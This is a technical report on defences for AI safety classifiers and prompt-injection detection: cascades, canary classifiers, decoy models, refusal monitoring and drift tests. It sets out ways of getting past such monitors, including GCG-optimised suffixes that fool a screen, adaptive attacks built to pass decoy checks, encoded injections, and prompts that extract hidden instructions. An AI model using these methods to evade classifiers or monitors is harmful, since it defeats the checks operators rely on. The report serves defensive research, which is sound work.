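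The evidence on robustness is weaker because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for the separate filters, 226,000 queries would produce about four on average, and two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. But the comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between campaigns, and the systems protected different main models.

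No single attack on either cascade in the bounty programme obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and substantial effort. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the probe cascade, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. This partly answers the earlier concern about probes under direct attack, but it doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks by itself, since the red-teamers were attacking the whole system.

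Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when the company measured its own implementation of the older design, that system refused only 0.073% of real queries, which makes the drop about a third. The cascade of two language models refused even fewer queries.

The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the cascade scored real traffic without acting on it. Of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the stronger check, which cleared more than 99% of them, leaving about 500 flagged.

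### GitHub Next's gate

In Anthropic's cascades, a flag from the first screen leads to another check. GitHub Next's gate can also start with a test that uses less compute than the later ones, but a flag from this optional pre-check blocks the input immediately, and everything else goes to three language models. The pre-check therefore has to be precise, because no later step corrects its false alarms. If it misses something harmful, the language models may still catch it.

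The possible savings differ too. Such a pre-check saves the cost of running the later models only on the inputs it blocks. If 1% of inputs are harmful, a pre-check that blocks no harmless inputs can save at most about 1% of that cost. The team found regular expressions, which search for fixed patterns of text, too brittle and too prone to false alarms, and was experimenting with a fine-tuned classifier instead.

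Each of the three language models receives the input and a narrow question, has no tools, and can return only "harmful" or "harmless". The majority vote decides the label. If each model missed 5% of harmful inputs and their mistakes were independent, two or more would miss the same harmful input only 0.7% of the time. But models often make the same mistakes, so the team uses models from different companies.

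A written policy defines what counts as harmful, and the operator can replace that policy without changing the rest of the gate. In the software update described earlier, the harmful part is the README text under a policy against prompt injection, and the installation script under a policy against malicious packages.

GitHub Next tested the gate in June 2026 on 400 software updates and 190 model conversations, half of them harmful. The best trio of cheaper models missed 4 of the 295 harmful inputs, while Claude Opus 4.8, a more expensive model, missed 3 on its own. Neither blocked any harmless inputs. The trio processed 31 million tokens compared with Opus's 19 million, because each model read every input. At GitHub Copilot's prices at the time, its three calls still cost less than half as much as one call to Opus. An even cheaper trio also missed 4 harmful inputs but blocked 3 harmless ones.

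A difference of one missed input is weak evidence about which setup is safer. The false-positive rate could also still be around 1%, even though the test produced no false alarms among 295 harmless inputs. At that rate, if one software update in 1,000 were malicious, the gate would block about ten harmless updates for every malicious one.

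## Comparing the scores of two classifiers

An attacker can get past a cascade with an optimised suffix that fools only the screen, because the prompt then never reaches the stronger check. An operator can instead send every prompt to two classifiers and compare their scores.

The comparison helps only if an attack that misleads the primary classifier leaves the canary's score high. Optimised suffixes often do.

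### Why a suffix that fools one classifier may not fool another

An optimised suffix works because of accidental associations that one classifier learned in training, such as a link between a rare word fragment and harmless text. A second classifier learns different accidental ones, so the same tokens may have little effect on it.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each classifier adds a contribution from the request to one from the suffix, then applies the sigmoid function to the sum to get a harm score.

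| | Request | Suffix | Total | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary classifier | 3.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Canary | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

The search picked 20 tokens that lower the primary's total by an average of 0.3 each. The canary weights those tokens differently, some positively and some negatively, so their effects on its total mostly cancel out. The search exploits the quirks of real classifiers in a similar way, although those classifiers do more than add up token weights.

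Two classifiers may also divide the same text into different tokens. Leong found that Llama Guard 3 needs about 1.73 times as many tokens as DeBERTa for random strings, so a suffix of 20 DeBERTa tokens becomes about 35 Llama Guard tokens. Replacing one of DeBERTa's tokens can therefore change several of Llama Guard's at once. Leong suggested that this makes suffixes less likely to carry over from one classifier to the other, but did not test this.

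Leong tested Llama Guard on 50 prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. None of the suffixes pushed Llama Guard's score below its threshold, although some lowered it, for instance from about 0.99 to 0.81. With only 50 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 7%.

Attacks that change the wording of a text transfer between classifiers more often. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues studied 63 classifiers of news articles and film reviews in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020). They replaced words with synonyms until one classifier gave the wrong label, then tested the altered text on the others. With one of their two attack methods, news articles altered to fool an LSTM (an older type of neural network) also fooled other LSTMs 45% of the time and BERT-type encoders, which are related to DeBERTa, 19% of the time. Articles altered to fool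 a BERT-type encoder fooled LSTMs 36% of the time and other BERT-type encoders 40% of the time.

These classifiers sorted texts by topic or sentiment, so the percentages may not apply to harm scores. Still, many classifiers rely on the same indicative words, and replacing those words can cause several classifiers to misclassify a text at once. Leong's result of 0 in 50 is therefore poor evidence about attacks that reword the request.

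Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak transfers from one language model to another depends on how strong it is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They studied models that answer prompts rather than classifiers, but the same reasoning suggests that a near-copy of the primary classifier would make a poor canary.

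### Two alarm rules

A *disagreement alarm* goes off when the two harm scores are too far apart:

|f_canary − f_primary| > t

Here f_canary and f_primary are the two scores, and t is a threshold set using clean prompts, which nobody has altered to fool a classifier. Leong set t at the 95th percentile of the score differences on clean prompts. To find it, an operator runs both classifiers on, say, 1,000 clean prompts, sorts the differences from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. About 5% of similar clean prompts will then raise a false alarm. A higher percentile gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

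A *rescue alarm* goes off when the primary classifier passes a prompt that the canary scores as harmful:

f_primary < 0.5 and f_canary ≥ 0.5

The size of the gap doesn't matter for this rule. The table applies both rules to six pairs of scores, with an invented disagreement threshold of 0.30.

| Primary's score | Canary's score | Difference | Disagreement alarm | Rescue alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
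| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.41 | Yes | No |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.93 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | No | No |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | No | No |

Scores of 0.02 and 0.97 trigger both alarms and fit the pattern of a successful attack on the primary classifier. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 trigger only the rescue alarm, which is weak evidence of an attack in this case because both scores are borderline and nearly equal.

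If the primary classifier gives a prompt a score of 0.04 and the canary gives it 0.45, only the disagreement alarm goes off, because the canary's score is much higher but still below 0.5. The alarm also goes off if the primary gives a score of 0.96 and the canary gives 0.03, even though the primary blocks the prompt. In that case, the alarm may reveal that the primary has blocked something harmless. An operator who cares only about missed attacks can ignore cases where the primary's score is higher.

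### Leong's test with optimised suffixes

Leong's primary classifier was the fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder. The three canaries were Llama Guard 3, Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and Text-Moderation, an encoder with the same architecture as the primary. The GCG search attacked the primary on 100 prompts, and 49 ended with a score below 0.5. Two of those had started below 0.5, and the other 47 are the successful attacks mentioned earlier. Leong kept all 49 in the test because a canary must handle every prompt the primary passes.

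| Canary | Type of suffix | Prompts flagged, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Optimised | 37 (76%) |
| Text-Moderation | Optimised | 46 (94%) |
| Either of these two | Optimised | 48 (98%) |
| Any of the three canaries | Optimised | 48 (98%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Random | 6 (12%) |

These figures use the disagreement alarm. Leong appended 20 random tokens to the same prompts to check whether gibberish alone would set off the alarm. The random suffixes set it off far less often than the optimised ones, and the average difference between the two classifiers' scores was 0.21, compared with 0.78 for the optimised suffixes. Presumably, a random suffix usually leaves the primary classifier's score high, so the two classifiers still agree.

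The effect also depended on which classifiers Leong compared. Among the six possible pairs of the four classifiers, optimised suffixes produced clearly different disagreement from random ones only in the three pairs that included the attacked DeBERTa. An operator therefore has to compare the canary with the classifier under attack, since comparing two canaries would reveal little.

Llama Guard's 12 misses were probably caused more by the requests than by the suffixes. None of the 50 suffixes in the direct test pushed its score below the threshold, which suggests that many of the missed prompts had low scores even before a suffix was added. If so, a canary's ordinary ability to recognise harmful requests limits how well it can detect attacks on another classifier.

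The study is a single-author preprint with small samples, and its latest version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. Some of these matter for choosing a canary. For example, the previous version reported that two language models had no false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts, when they had 7 and 6. It also misidentified the primary classifier as a larger version of DeBERTa. The corrections did not reverse the main findings about canaries, but those findings come from attacks against one primary classifier, and a difference of a few prompts out of 49 could easily be chance.

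There is much less evidence about attacks that use ordinary language. In another test, GPT-5.1 reworded 30 harmful requests over 20 rounds, using DeBERTa's score as feedback. Only one request scored below 0.5, at 0.47. The language model gpt-4o-mini, acting as the canary, scored it 1.0. One successful attack is far too few to estimate how often a canary would catch reworded prompts. Leong had planned to test 100 prompts with 100 rounds each, which might have produced more successful attacks.

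### Whether the two classifiers should have different designs

A canary with a different architecture seems a natural choice because it should have different weaknesses. Earlier work on images partly supports this. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, paired image classifiers with different structures and attacked one member of each pair. They trained a third classifier to recognise attacks from the output probabilities of both, rather than setting a threshold on the difference between them. It detected 91% to 97% of the gradient-based attacks. They argue that structural differences increase the mismatch between the paired classifiers, but the experiment doesn't show how well two similar classifiers would have done.

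Two models with the same architecture may differ enough to reveal an attack if they are trained differently. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) describes a detector for image attacks that uses two such models. Training makes the second model rely less on the features that matter most to the first. The system raises an alarm when the two models assign an image to different classes, and it takes its normal answers from the first model alone.

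Leong's test of whether architecture affects the difference between two classifiers' scores was inconclusive. Sharing an architecture explained only 1.1% of the variation in these differences. If architecture had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The largest average difference, 0.90, was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which share an architecture. But the six pairs were drawn from only four models, too few to rule out an effect.

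The choice of prompts may also have favoured Text-Moderation. DeBERTa had scored nearly all 49 as harmful before the attack. Text-Moderation was trained on the same dataset, so it was likely to score them as harmful too. Llama Guard was trained differently and may have scored some of them as harmless even before the attack. A canary similar to the primary might therefore look better in this test but share more of the primary's mistakes on unaltered prompts.

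Yuan and colleagues compared far more models and found that whether an attack carried over depended most on how a classifier divides text into tokens, and then on its architecture. Their results give an operator some reason to prefer a canary with a different tokeniser, though the attacks they tested used synonyms, not optimised suffixes.

### Using more than one canary

An operator with several canaries can raise an alarm whenever any of them does. This catches more attacks but also adds up their mistakes. If each canary has a false-positive rate of r and the mistakes are independent, the combined rate for k canaries is:

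combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If each canary has a 5% error rate and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes a mistake on a given prompt is 9.75% for two canaries and 14.3% for three. The chance would be 5% if the canaries always made mistakes on the same prompts, and 10% for two or 15% for three if no two ever made a mistake on the same prompt.

To keep the total at or below 5%, an operator can allow each of two canaries a rate of only 2.5%. Each canary then needs a higher disagreement threshold, which may lose some of the extra detections. Leong did not make this adjustment, so comparing the 48 out of 49 for two canaries with the 46 for Text-Moderation alone probably favours the two canaries too much. The third canary could have added at most one detection, so its failure to add any is weak evidence about whether a third canary is worth having.

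Alternatively, the operator can require several detectors to agree before raising an alarm. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) analyses such a system, in which detectors attached to different layers of one language model vote on each input. If the detectors' mistakes are roughly independent, adding detectors makes false alarms rarer. The table shows the arithmetic for detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 10%.

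| Number of detectors | False-positive rate if any one can raise the alarm | False-positive rate if more than half must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for layers of the same model, which process the same text one after another. An unusual but harmless prompt may cause errors at many layers.

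Requiring both classifiers to agree also means missing more attacks. In Leong's experiment, Text-Moderation flagged 46 prompts, Llama Guard flagged 37, and at least one of them flagged 48, so both flagged 35. Requiring both alarms would therefore have caught 71% of the attacks, compared with 98% if either alarm were enough. In return, the false-positive rate would be at most 5%, and only 0.25% if the mistakes were independent. Attacks would also be easier, since evading either canary would prevent the alarm.

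*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that combines the verdicts of several evaluator models. MLCommons keeps the combining rule secret so that developers can't tune their models to get a perfect score. An operator could keep its choice of canaries and its combining rule secret for a similar reason, although an attacker may be able to infer something about them from which prompts get blocked.

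### General-purpose language models as canaries

Leong also had 20 general-purpose language models rate the 49 prompts that DeBERTa had missed. This test used the rescue alarm. Since DeBERTa scored every prompt below 0.5, a canary score of 0.5 or more counted as a detection. Because the rule is different, the results aren't directly comparable with those for Llama Guard and Text-Moderation.

| Canary | Attacks flagged, out of 49 | False positives in 1,000 harmless prompts | Cost per 1,000 calls |
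|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 41 (84%) | 7 | $0.033 |
| gpt-5.1 | 46 (94%) | 6 | $0.30 |

For a service with a million prompts a day, gpt-4o-mini would cost about $33 a day and raise up to 7,000 false alarms. If 100 of those prompts contained attacks like the ones in the test, it would catch about 84, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. GPT-5.1 would cost about $300 a day, catch about 94 attacks and raise up to 6,000 false alarms. Both could raise somewhat fewer false alarms in practice, because a prompt triggers a rescue alarm only if the primary classifier also passes it. The samples are too small to show that GPT-5.1 has the lower false-positive rate.

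Across the 19 models that gave usable scores, the share of attacks detected ranged from 49% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite to 96% for claude-opus-4-5. More expensive models tended to detect more attacks, but the trend was weak. A tight token limit kept some other models from returning any score.

The language models' scores seem to depend mostly on the request rather than the suffix. When Leong gave the models the same harmful requests without suffixes, a model's average score typically changed by only 0.035, whereas the attack had lowered DeBERTa's score by about 0.8. Leong also added optimised suffixes to 20 harmless prompts, and GPT-5.1 flagged none of them.

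Some failures don't show up in the averages. Leong tested 980 combinations of a model and a prompt, and in 59 of them the suffix moved the score from 0.5 or above to below 0.5. Most of these drops were large. For one prompt, this happened with 8 of the 20 models, but no prompt got past all of them.

If the operator's system reveals the score, attackers can change a suffix repeatedly and watch the score, even without gradients. In one small test, this lowered gpt-4o-mini's score from about 0.83 to no less than 0.63. Ten longer runs of 500 rounds each also failed to bring a score below 0.5, but with only ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Leong did not test prompts that attack the canary itself, such as text that tells it to reply with 0.0. A general-purpose language model follows instructions, so such prompts could be a more serious threat than optimised suffixes.

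Canaries can also perform worse in languages other than English. When Leong translated the prompts into Spanish, gpt-4o-mini flagged 31 of the 49, down from 41 in English. Adding the suffix made almost no difference in Spanish either, so the model was failing to recognise the requests themselves. A larger follow-up with claude-sonnet-4-5 found a drop of about 20 percentage points in Mandarin and 8 in Arabic. Operators with users in several languages therefore need to test a canary in each language.

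These results may not apply to newer models. Leong later tested claude-sonnet-5, gemini-3.6-flash and gemini-3.7-flash but withdrew the results. Because of a programming mistake, the prompts labelled harmful and those labelled harmless were made from the same 60-character fragments, so there was no difference for the models to detect.

### Disagreement without an attack

Two safety classifiers can also disagree because a case is difficult or because they define harm differently. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares the guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on 200 harmful requests and other models' answers to them. The two agreed on 186 cases (93%). Although nobody had attacked either one, they disagreed on the other 14, and each was the stricter one in 7 of those.

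How often two classifiers disagree depends heavily on the type of conversation. *MUSE* (2026) compares WildGuard with a GPT-based judge. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 plain requests and their answers, but on 78% of 290 turns from longer conversations in which an attacker kept trying to get harmful help. Most disagreements concerned fiction or role-play in which the model had partly complied. WildGuard counted partial help as harmful, while the judge had a separate label for it.

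Both comparisons involve answers as well as prompts, so the percentages are only a rough guide for a canary that reads prompts alone. They suggest that a disagreement threshold set on plain questions could produce far too many alarms on a service for novelists, so the clean prompts used to set the threshold should come from the service's own traffic. A single alarm doesn't prove that somebody has attacked the primary classifier, though repeated disagreement over similar prompts is stronger evidence.

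### When both classifiers agree

Comparing two classifiers' scores can't find harmful prompts in general. Leong showed this with gpt-4o-mini as the primary classifier and gpt-4.1 as the canary. In the test, 20 of the 50 harmful prompts had suffixes optimised against DeBERTa. Those suffixes didn't affect the two language models, which gave the harmful prompts average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. Because both models already classified the prompts as harmful, disagreement between their scores flagged only 1 of the 50.

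That result isn't dangerous in itself, since the primary classifier would have blocked most of the prompts. It does show that the high detection rates in Leong's other experiments apply only to prompts that have already fooled the primary. For a rescue alarm, the share of all harmful prompts flagged is:

share flagged = (share the primary misses) × (share of those that the canary catches)

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful prompts and the primary classifier blocks 900. If the canary catches 60 of the other 100, the rescue alarm flags only 6% of all harmful prompts but 60% of those the primary missed. The remaining 40 get low scores from both classifiers, just as harmless prompts do. If the two classifiers start to agree more often, both may have improved or they may now make the same mistakes, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

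An attacker can also aim for low scores from both classifiers. In Leong's test, attackers who had the weights of two closely related classifiers ended with both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts, some of which had started with a low score.

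## Decoy models and refusals as warning signs

Comparing two harm scores can't reveal a harmful prompt that both classifiers score as harmless, but an operator can also test what the prompt does to a language model. A *decoy model* is a weak language model that receives the prompt before the main model does. It has no tools or private data, and users never see its output. A program checks that output for signs that the prompt has overridden the decoy's instructions. If it finds any, the operator can block the prompt or pass it to the main model with a warning.

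### Copying a secret key

Cutwell's *Canary*, from 2023, is an early example. For each message, a program generates a random key of ten letters and digits. It then prompts the decoy to copy the message and the key into JSON, a standard format for labelled data. The program also builds the correct result with ordinary code. If the decoy's output differs from that result or isn't valid JSON, the program treats the message as a possible attack. Otherwise, it sends the message to the main model.

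Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when the shop opens on Sunday. The decoy returns the question and the key unchanged, so the message goes through. Another customer sends a message telling the model to forget the formatting task and print the chatbot's hidden instructions. If the decoy follows that instruction, its output no longer matches the message and key, and the program flags the message. The decoy is more likely to follow it because its instructions forbid changes to the message or the key "unless told to do so by the input message".

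The sample code appears to contain a mistake. Its function "is_prompt_injection" returns "true" when the output matches, but a mismatch is the warning sign according to both the written description and the project's README.

Harmless messages can also cause a mismatch. JSON requires special markings for quotation marks and line breaks, and a weak model may get these wrong or correct a spelling mistake as it copies. Ordinary requests are a bigger problem, because if a user asks for a poem about autumn, the decoy may write the poem instead of copying the request. Chatbot users are supposed to give instructions, so a decoy following one is not necessarily a sign of an attack. The method suits web pages and emails better, since there is usually no reason for them to contain instructions for a model.

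### Training a decoy to be easier to fool

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler version called known-answer detection. The decoy must repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows. If its output lacks the key, the program flags the text. The decoy doesn't have to copy the text, so it has fewer chances to make harmless mistakes.

The researchers used the language model Mistral-7B as the decoy and tested it on data for seven tasks, including spam detection and summarisation. It flagged 1% to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task. When they asked Mistral-7B directly whether each text contained injected instructions, it flagged 89% to 100% of the clean texts. At least for this model, behaviour was a much better signal than direct answers. The decoy still missed up to 21% of attacks optimised by an automated search.

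Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoy to be more vulnerable. First, a GCG search looks for a string that leads the main model to follow an injected instruction while the decoy still repeats the key. Next, training changes the decoy so that it loses the key on texts containing that string but still repeats it on clean texts. The two steps alternate for three rounds. With the default settings, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

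loss = −ln(p_clean) + ln(p_attacked)

Here p_clean is the probability that the decoy repeats the key after a clean text, and p_attacked is the same probability after an attacked text. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0. If training lowers p_attacked to 0.2 and leaves p_clean at 0.9, the loss falls to about −1.5.

The fine-tuned decoy flagged at most 1% of clean texts for any task and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. A version with 1 billion parameters did about as well and took 0.7 seconds per text, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. Fine-tuning the original decoy took about three hours on one graphics card.

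Attackers who know about the decoy can try to write prompts that pass its check. In one test, the attack told the model to repeat any text it had been asked to repeat and otherwise to follow the injected instruction. Against this and two other adaptive attacks, the fine-tuned decoy missed at most 6% of attacks for six of the seven tasks. The exception was sentiment analysis, where the model decides whether a text is positive or negative. The decoy missed 87% of attacks on this task when the attacker's aim was also to control a sentiment verdict. Such an attack needs only words that change the verdict, not an instruction that could distract the decoy from repeating the key.

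The low false-positive rates come from material such as text messages, which the main model was supposed to process rather than obey, so they are weak evidence of how often a decoy would flag ordinary chatbot requests.

### Little-canary

Little-canary, an open-source tool released in February 2026, checks for several kinds of behaviour rather than only for a missing key. Its decoy is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that can run on the operator's own computer, according to Hermes Labs' *Read the Behavior, Not the Input*.

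A filter first searches the prompt for known attack patterns. It also decodes text that someone has written backwards or in a simple code such as base64, then searches again. This takes about a millisecond. The decoy then responds to the original prompt, with random variation turned off, and a second program searches the response for four signs:

- The decoy speaks as a character that the prompt introduced.
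- It repeats or accepts an instruction from the prompt as its own.
- It reveals instructions it was supposed to keep private.
- It goes along with something it should have refused.

The operator can set little-canary to block suspicious prompts, only warn about them, or block clear cases and warn about ambiguous ones. The warning goes at the start of the main model's instructions and lists the signs the program found.

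Hermes Labs tested little-canary on 208 attack prompts with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model. Claude alone refused 69.2% of them, and 64 got through. Together, little-canary and Claude stopped 98.6%, and 3 got through. Little-canary added about 250 milliseconds of delay.

The company also reports no false positives on a separate set of harmless prompts but doesn't state the size of that set. Hermes Labs' *Little Canary*, the tool's documentation, reports 0 false positives on 40 realistic chatbot prompts. This result appears alongside a different set of 160 attacks, so the 40 prompts may not be the same harmless set. With 40 prompts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 9%, which would mean 900 false alarms a day on a service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts daily.

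It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the decoy. In the test with 160 attacks, the filter and decoy together blocked only 37%. At that rate, they would have blocked 77 of the 208 attacks. For the tool to stop 61 more attacks than Claude did alone, either most of those 77 would have to be attacks that Claude had failed to refuse, or the warnings would have to account for much of the improvement. This is only a rough check, because the two tests used different prompts and the tool may have changed between them. A better check would be to attach the same warning to every prompt and see whether Claude did just as well without the decoy.

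Hermes Labs ran these tests on its own product and has no data from live services. There appears to be no independent evaluation of little-canary.

### Whether a weak model's failure predicts danger

Hermes Labs argues that a weaker decoy is a better detector because attacks compromise it more easily. But a decoy helps only if the attacks that work on the main model also work on the decoy.

Some evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition where 464 participants attacked 13 AI models. Each attack had to make an AI agent do something harmful and, in most cases, hide it from the user. The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other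 models. None of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

If one of the other models had been a decoy for Claude, it would therefore have missed 19% to 56% of the dangerous attacks. Some of those misses may be due to chance, since attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The decoy would also have raised alarms about many attacks that couldn't harm Claude. Such an alarm shows that someone is attacking the service, but it is poor evidence that the main model is in danger.

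These results may not apply to very small decoys. Qwen3 VL has 235 billion parameters, over 150 times as many as little-canary's decoy. A small model may not understand an attack that a larger one would follow. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same tasks with and without injected instructions.

| Model | Clean tasks completed | Injected instructions followed |
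|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (compressed) | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model followed fewer injected instructions than the 7-billion-parameter one, so it would have missed some attacks that worked on the larger model. It also failed 8% of the clean tasks, which could produce many false alarms in a design like cutwell's, where any failed task counts as a warning.

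An older prompt injection test, from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), showed a similar pattern. The smallest models couldn't repeat or capitalise text, somewhat larger models could, and still larger ones began to follow the injected instructions instead. Today's small models have had much more training, so the model sizes at which these changes happened no longer apply.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports that the larger Llama and Gemma models were more robust than the smaller ones, but it found no consistent link between size and robustness across models. An operator should therefore choose a decoy by testing which attacks work on it and on the main model, rather than assume that a small model is vulnerable.

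Encoded attacks are especially likely to get past a small decoy. Yu and colleagues found that direct injections succeeded 85% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but base64 injections succeeded only 45% of the time. Little-canary's filter decodes base64 for this reason, but attackers can invent other codes. In the test with 160 attacks, little-canary was effective against only 40% of encoded and disguised prompts, its lowest published rate for any attack category.

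Cutwell also points out that complex applications built around a language model are often easier to subvert than simple ones. A decoy with one short task might therefore resist a message that succeeds against the main application, even if the decoy's model is weaker. The developer recommends using the method alongside other safeguards.

### Harmful requests that leave the decoy unaffected

A plainly harmful request doesn't have to override any instructions. If a user asks for help breaking into a company's payroll system, as in the earlier example, Cutwell's decoy can copy the request and the key perfectly, and the program will detect nothing wrong. The decoy in known-answer detection can also repeat its key and ignore the request.

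Little-canary's decoy responds to the prompt, but it may refuse, which is normal behaviour. If it answers, the program might detect a failure to refuse, or it might detect nothing unusual. Hermes Labs says the tool detects compromised behaviour, not violations of content rules, so an operator who wants to stop dangerous requests still needs a classifier that recognises dangerous subjects.

Harmless role-play causes false positives. If a user asks the chatbot to talk like a pirate, a decoy that does so has adopted a persona from the prompt, which is one of little-canary's warning signs.

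### The main model's own refusals

An operator can also monitor the main model's refusals without using a decoy. In March 2026, the security company Tenable (2026) introduced Model Refusal Detection, which treats a refusal as a sign that someone may be attacking or misusing the service. Attackers often reword a refused request and try again, so early refusals may come before a successful attempt.

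Some refusals aren't suspicious, such as when a text-only model declines to make a video because it can't. Tenable filters these out and combines the rest with its analysis of users' prompts and agents' actions. Its researchers also sorted refusals by wording. One type is a firm, unambiguous "no" to an extremely harmful request, and another includes sympathetic language because the user seems distressed. Tenable calls refusals a "high-fidelity" signal but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

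HiddenLayer, another security company, sells a similar product that also tracks refusals caused by an operator's own rules. For instance, an operator could tell the main model to show customers only their own stored card details. A refusal under that rule may reveal an attempt to get another customer's data, even though a general harm classifier would not recognise the request as harmful.

Refusals and decoys respond to different inputs:

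| Input | Decoy | Main model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for something dangerous | Often no warning | Usually a warning |
| Injection that works only on the decoy | Warning | Warning only if the main model openly refuses |
| Attack that works on both models | Warning | No warning |
| Attack that works only on the main model | No warning | No warning |

The main model can resist an injection without refusing. If a web page contains an injected instruction, the model may ignore it and summarise the rest of the page. The user then gets a normal answer, which contains no refusal to detect.

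A successful attack doesn't produce a refusal either, so the method depends on earlier failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, every failed attempt produces a refusal, and the operator gets an alarm after n refusals by the same user. If the attempts are independent, then:

chance of an alarm before the first success = (1 − q)^n

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that an attacker is refused at least three times before succeeding is 94%. With a method that works half the time, it falls to 12.5%. Someone who copies a reliable jailbreak from a forum may never be refused.

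An operator with access to the main model's token probabilities can sometimes detect a prompt that the model nearly refused. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Cannot". If the total is 0.05 for one prompt and 0.0005 for another, the model will probably answer both, but the first is much more suspicious. Prefix Probing, described earlier, uses longer openings in a similar way.

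The accuracy of refusal-based detection depends on the main model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a detector that uses only refusal tokens on three models. The detector recognised harmful prompts at similar rates with all three, but it flagged many more harmless prompts with Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B than with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was also more consistent, with one refusal token dominating on 98.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 61.3% for Qwen2-7B. An operator who switches to a new main model therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate again.

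## Detecting a change in traffic from a stream of scores

An operator can also look at many harm scores together instead of judging each prompt separately. As in the earlier example of a jailbreak that spreads from a forum, a cluster of unusual scores can reveal a new kind of misuse even if the primary classifier passes all the prompts.

A *distribution shift* is a change in the mix of prompts, and so in the pattern of scores, after the operator has calibrated a classifier. A monitor for such shifts needs only the scores, so nobody has to label the prompts, and the log doesn't have to contain their text. The monitor's *alarm latency* is the number of prompts between the start of the shift and the alarm.

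### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a standard way to measure how much two sets of numbers differ. *SafeML* (2020) applied it, along with several similar measures, to classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic. Leong used it to monitor safety classifiers, in four steps:

1. Collect harm scores from harmless traffic and freeze them as the reference.
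2. Keep the latest *w* scores in a window, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. For every possible score x, compare the share of the window at or below x with the share of the reference at or below x.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold.

The largest difference is called D:

D = sup |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

F_window(x) and F_reference(x) are the two shares, and "sup" means the largest value over all x. The table shows the calculation at five scores, using invented numbers.

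| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Window scores at or below x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 67% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 97% | 96% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 0.00 |

The share of scores at or below 0.1 has fallen from 95% to 70%, so D is at least 0.25. D could be larger if the gap is wider at a score not in the table. Most of the new prompts score between 0.2 and 0.4. The share above 0.5 is still 2%, so an operator who counted only blocked prompts would see no change.

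### Setting the threshold

D is rarely zero even when the traffic hasn't changed, because two samples differ by chance. For a single comparison of n scores with m others, the textbook threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). That is 0.19 for two sets of 100 scores, and 0.15 for a window of 100 and a reference of 500. A monitor that repeats the comparison after every prompt has many more chances of a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold.

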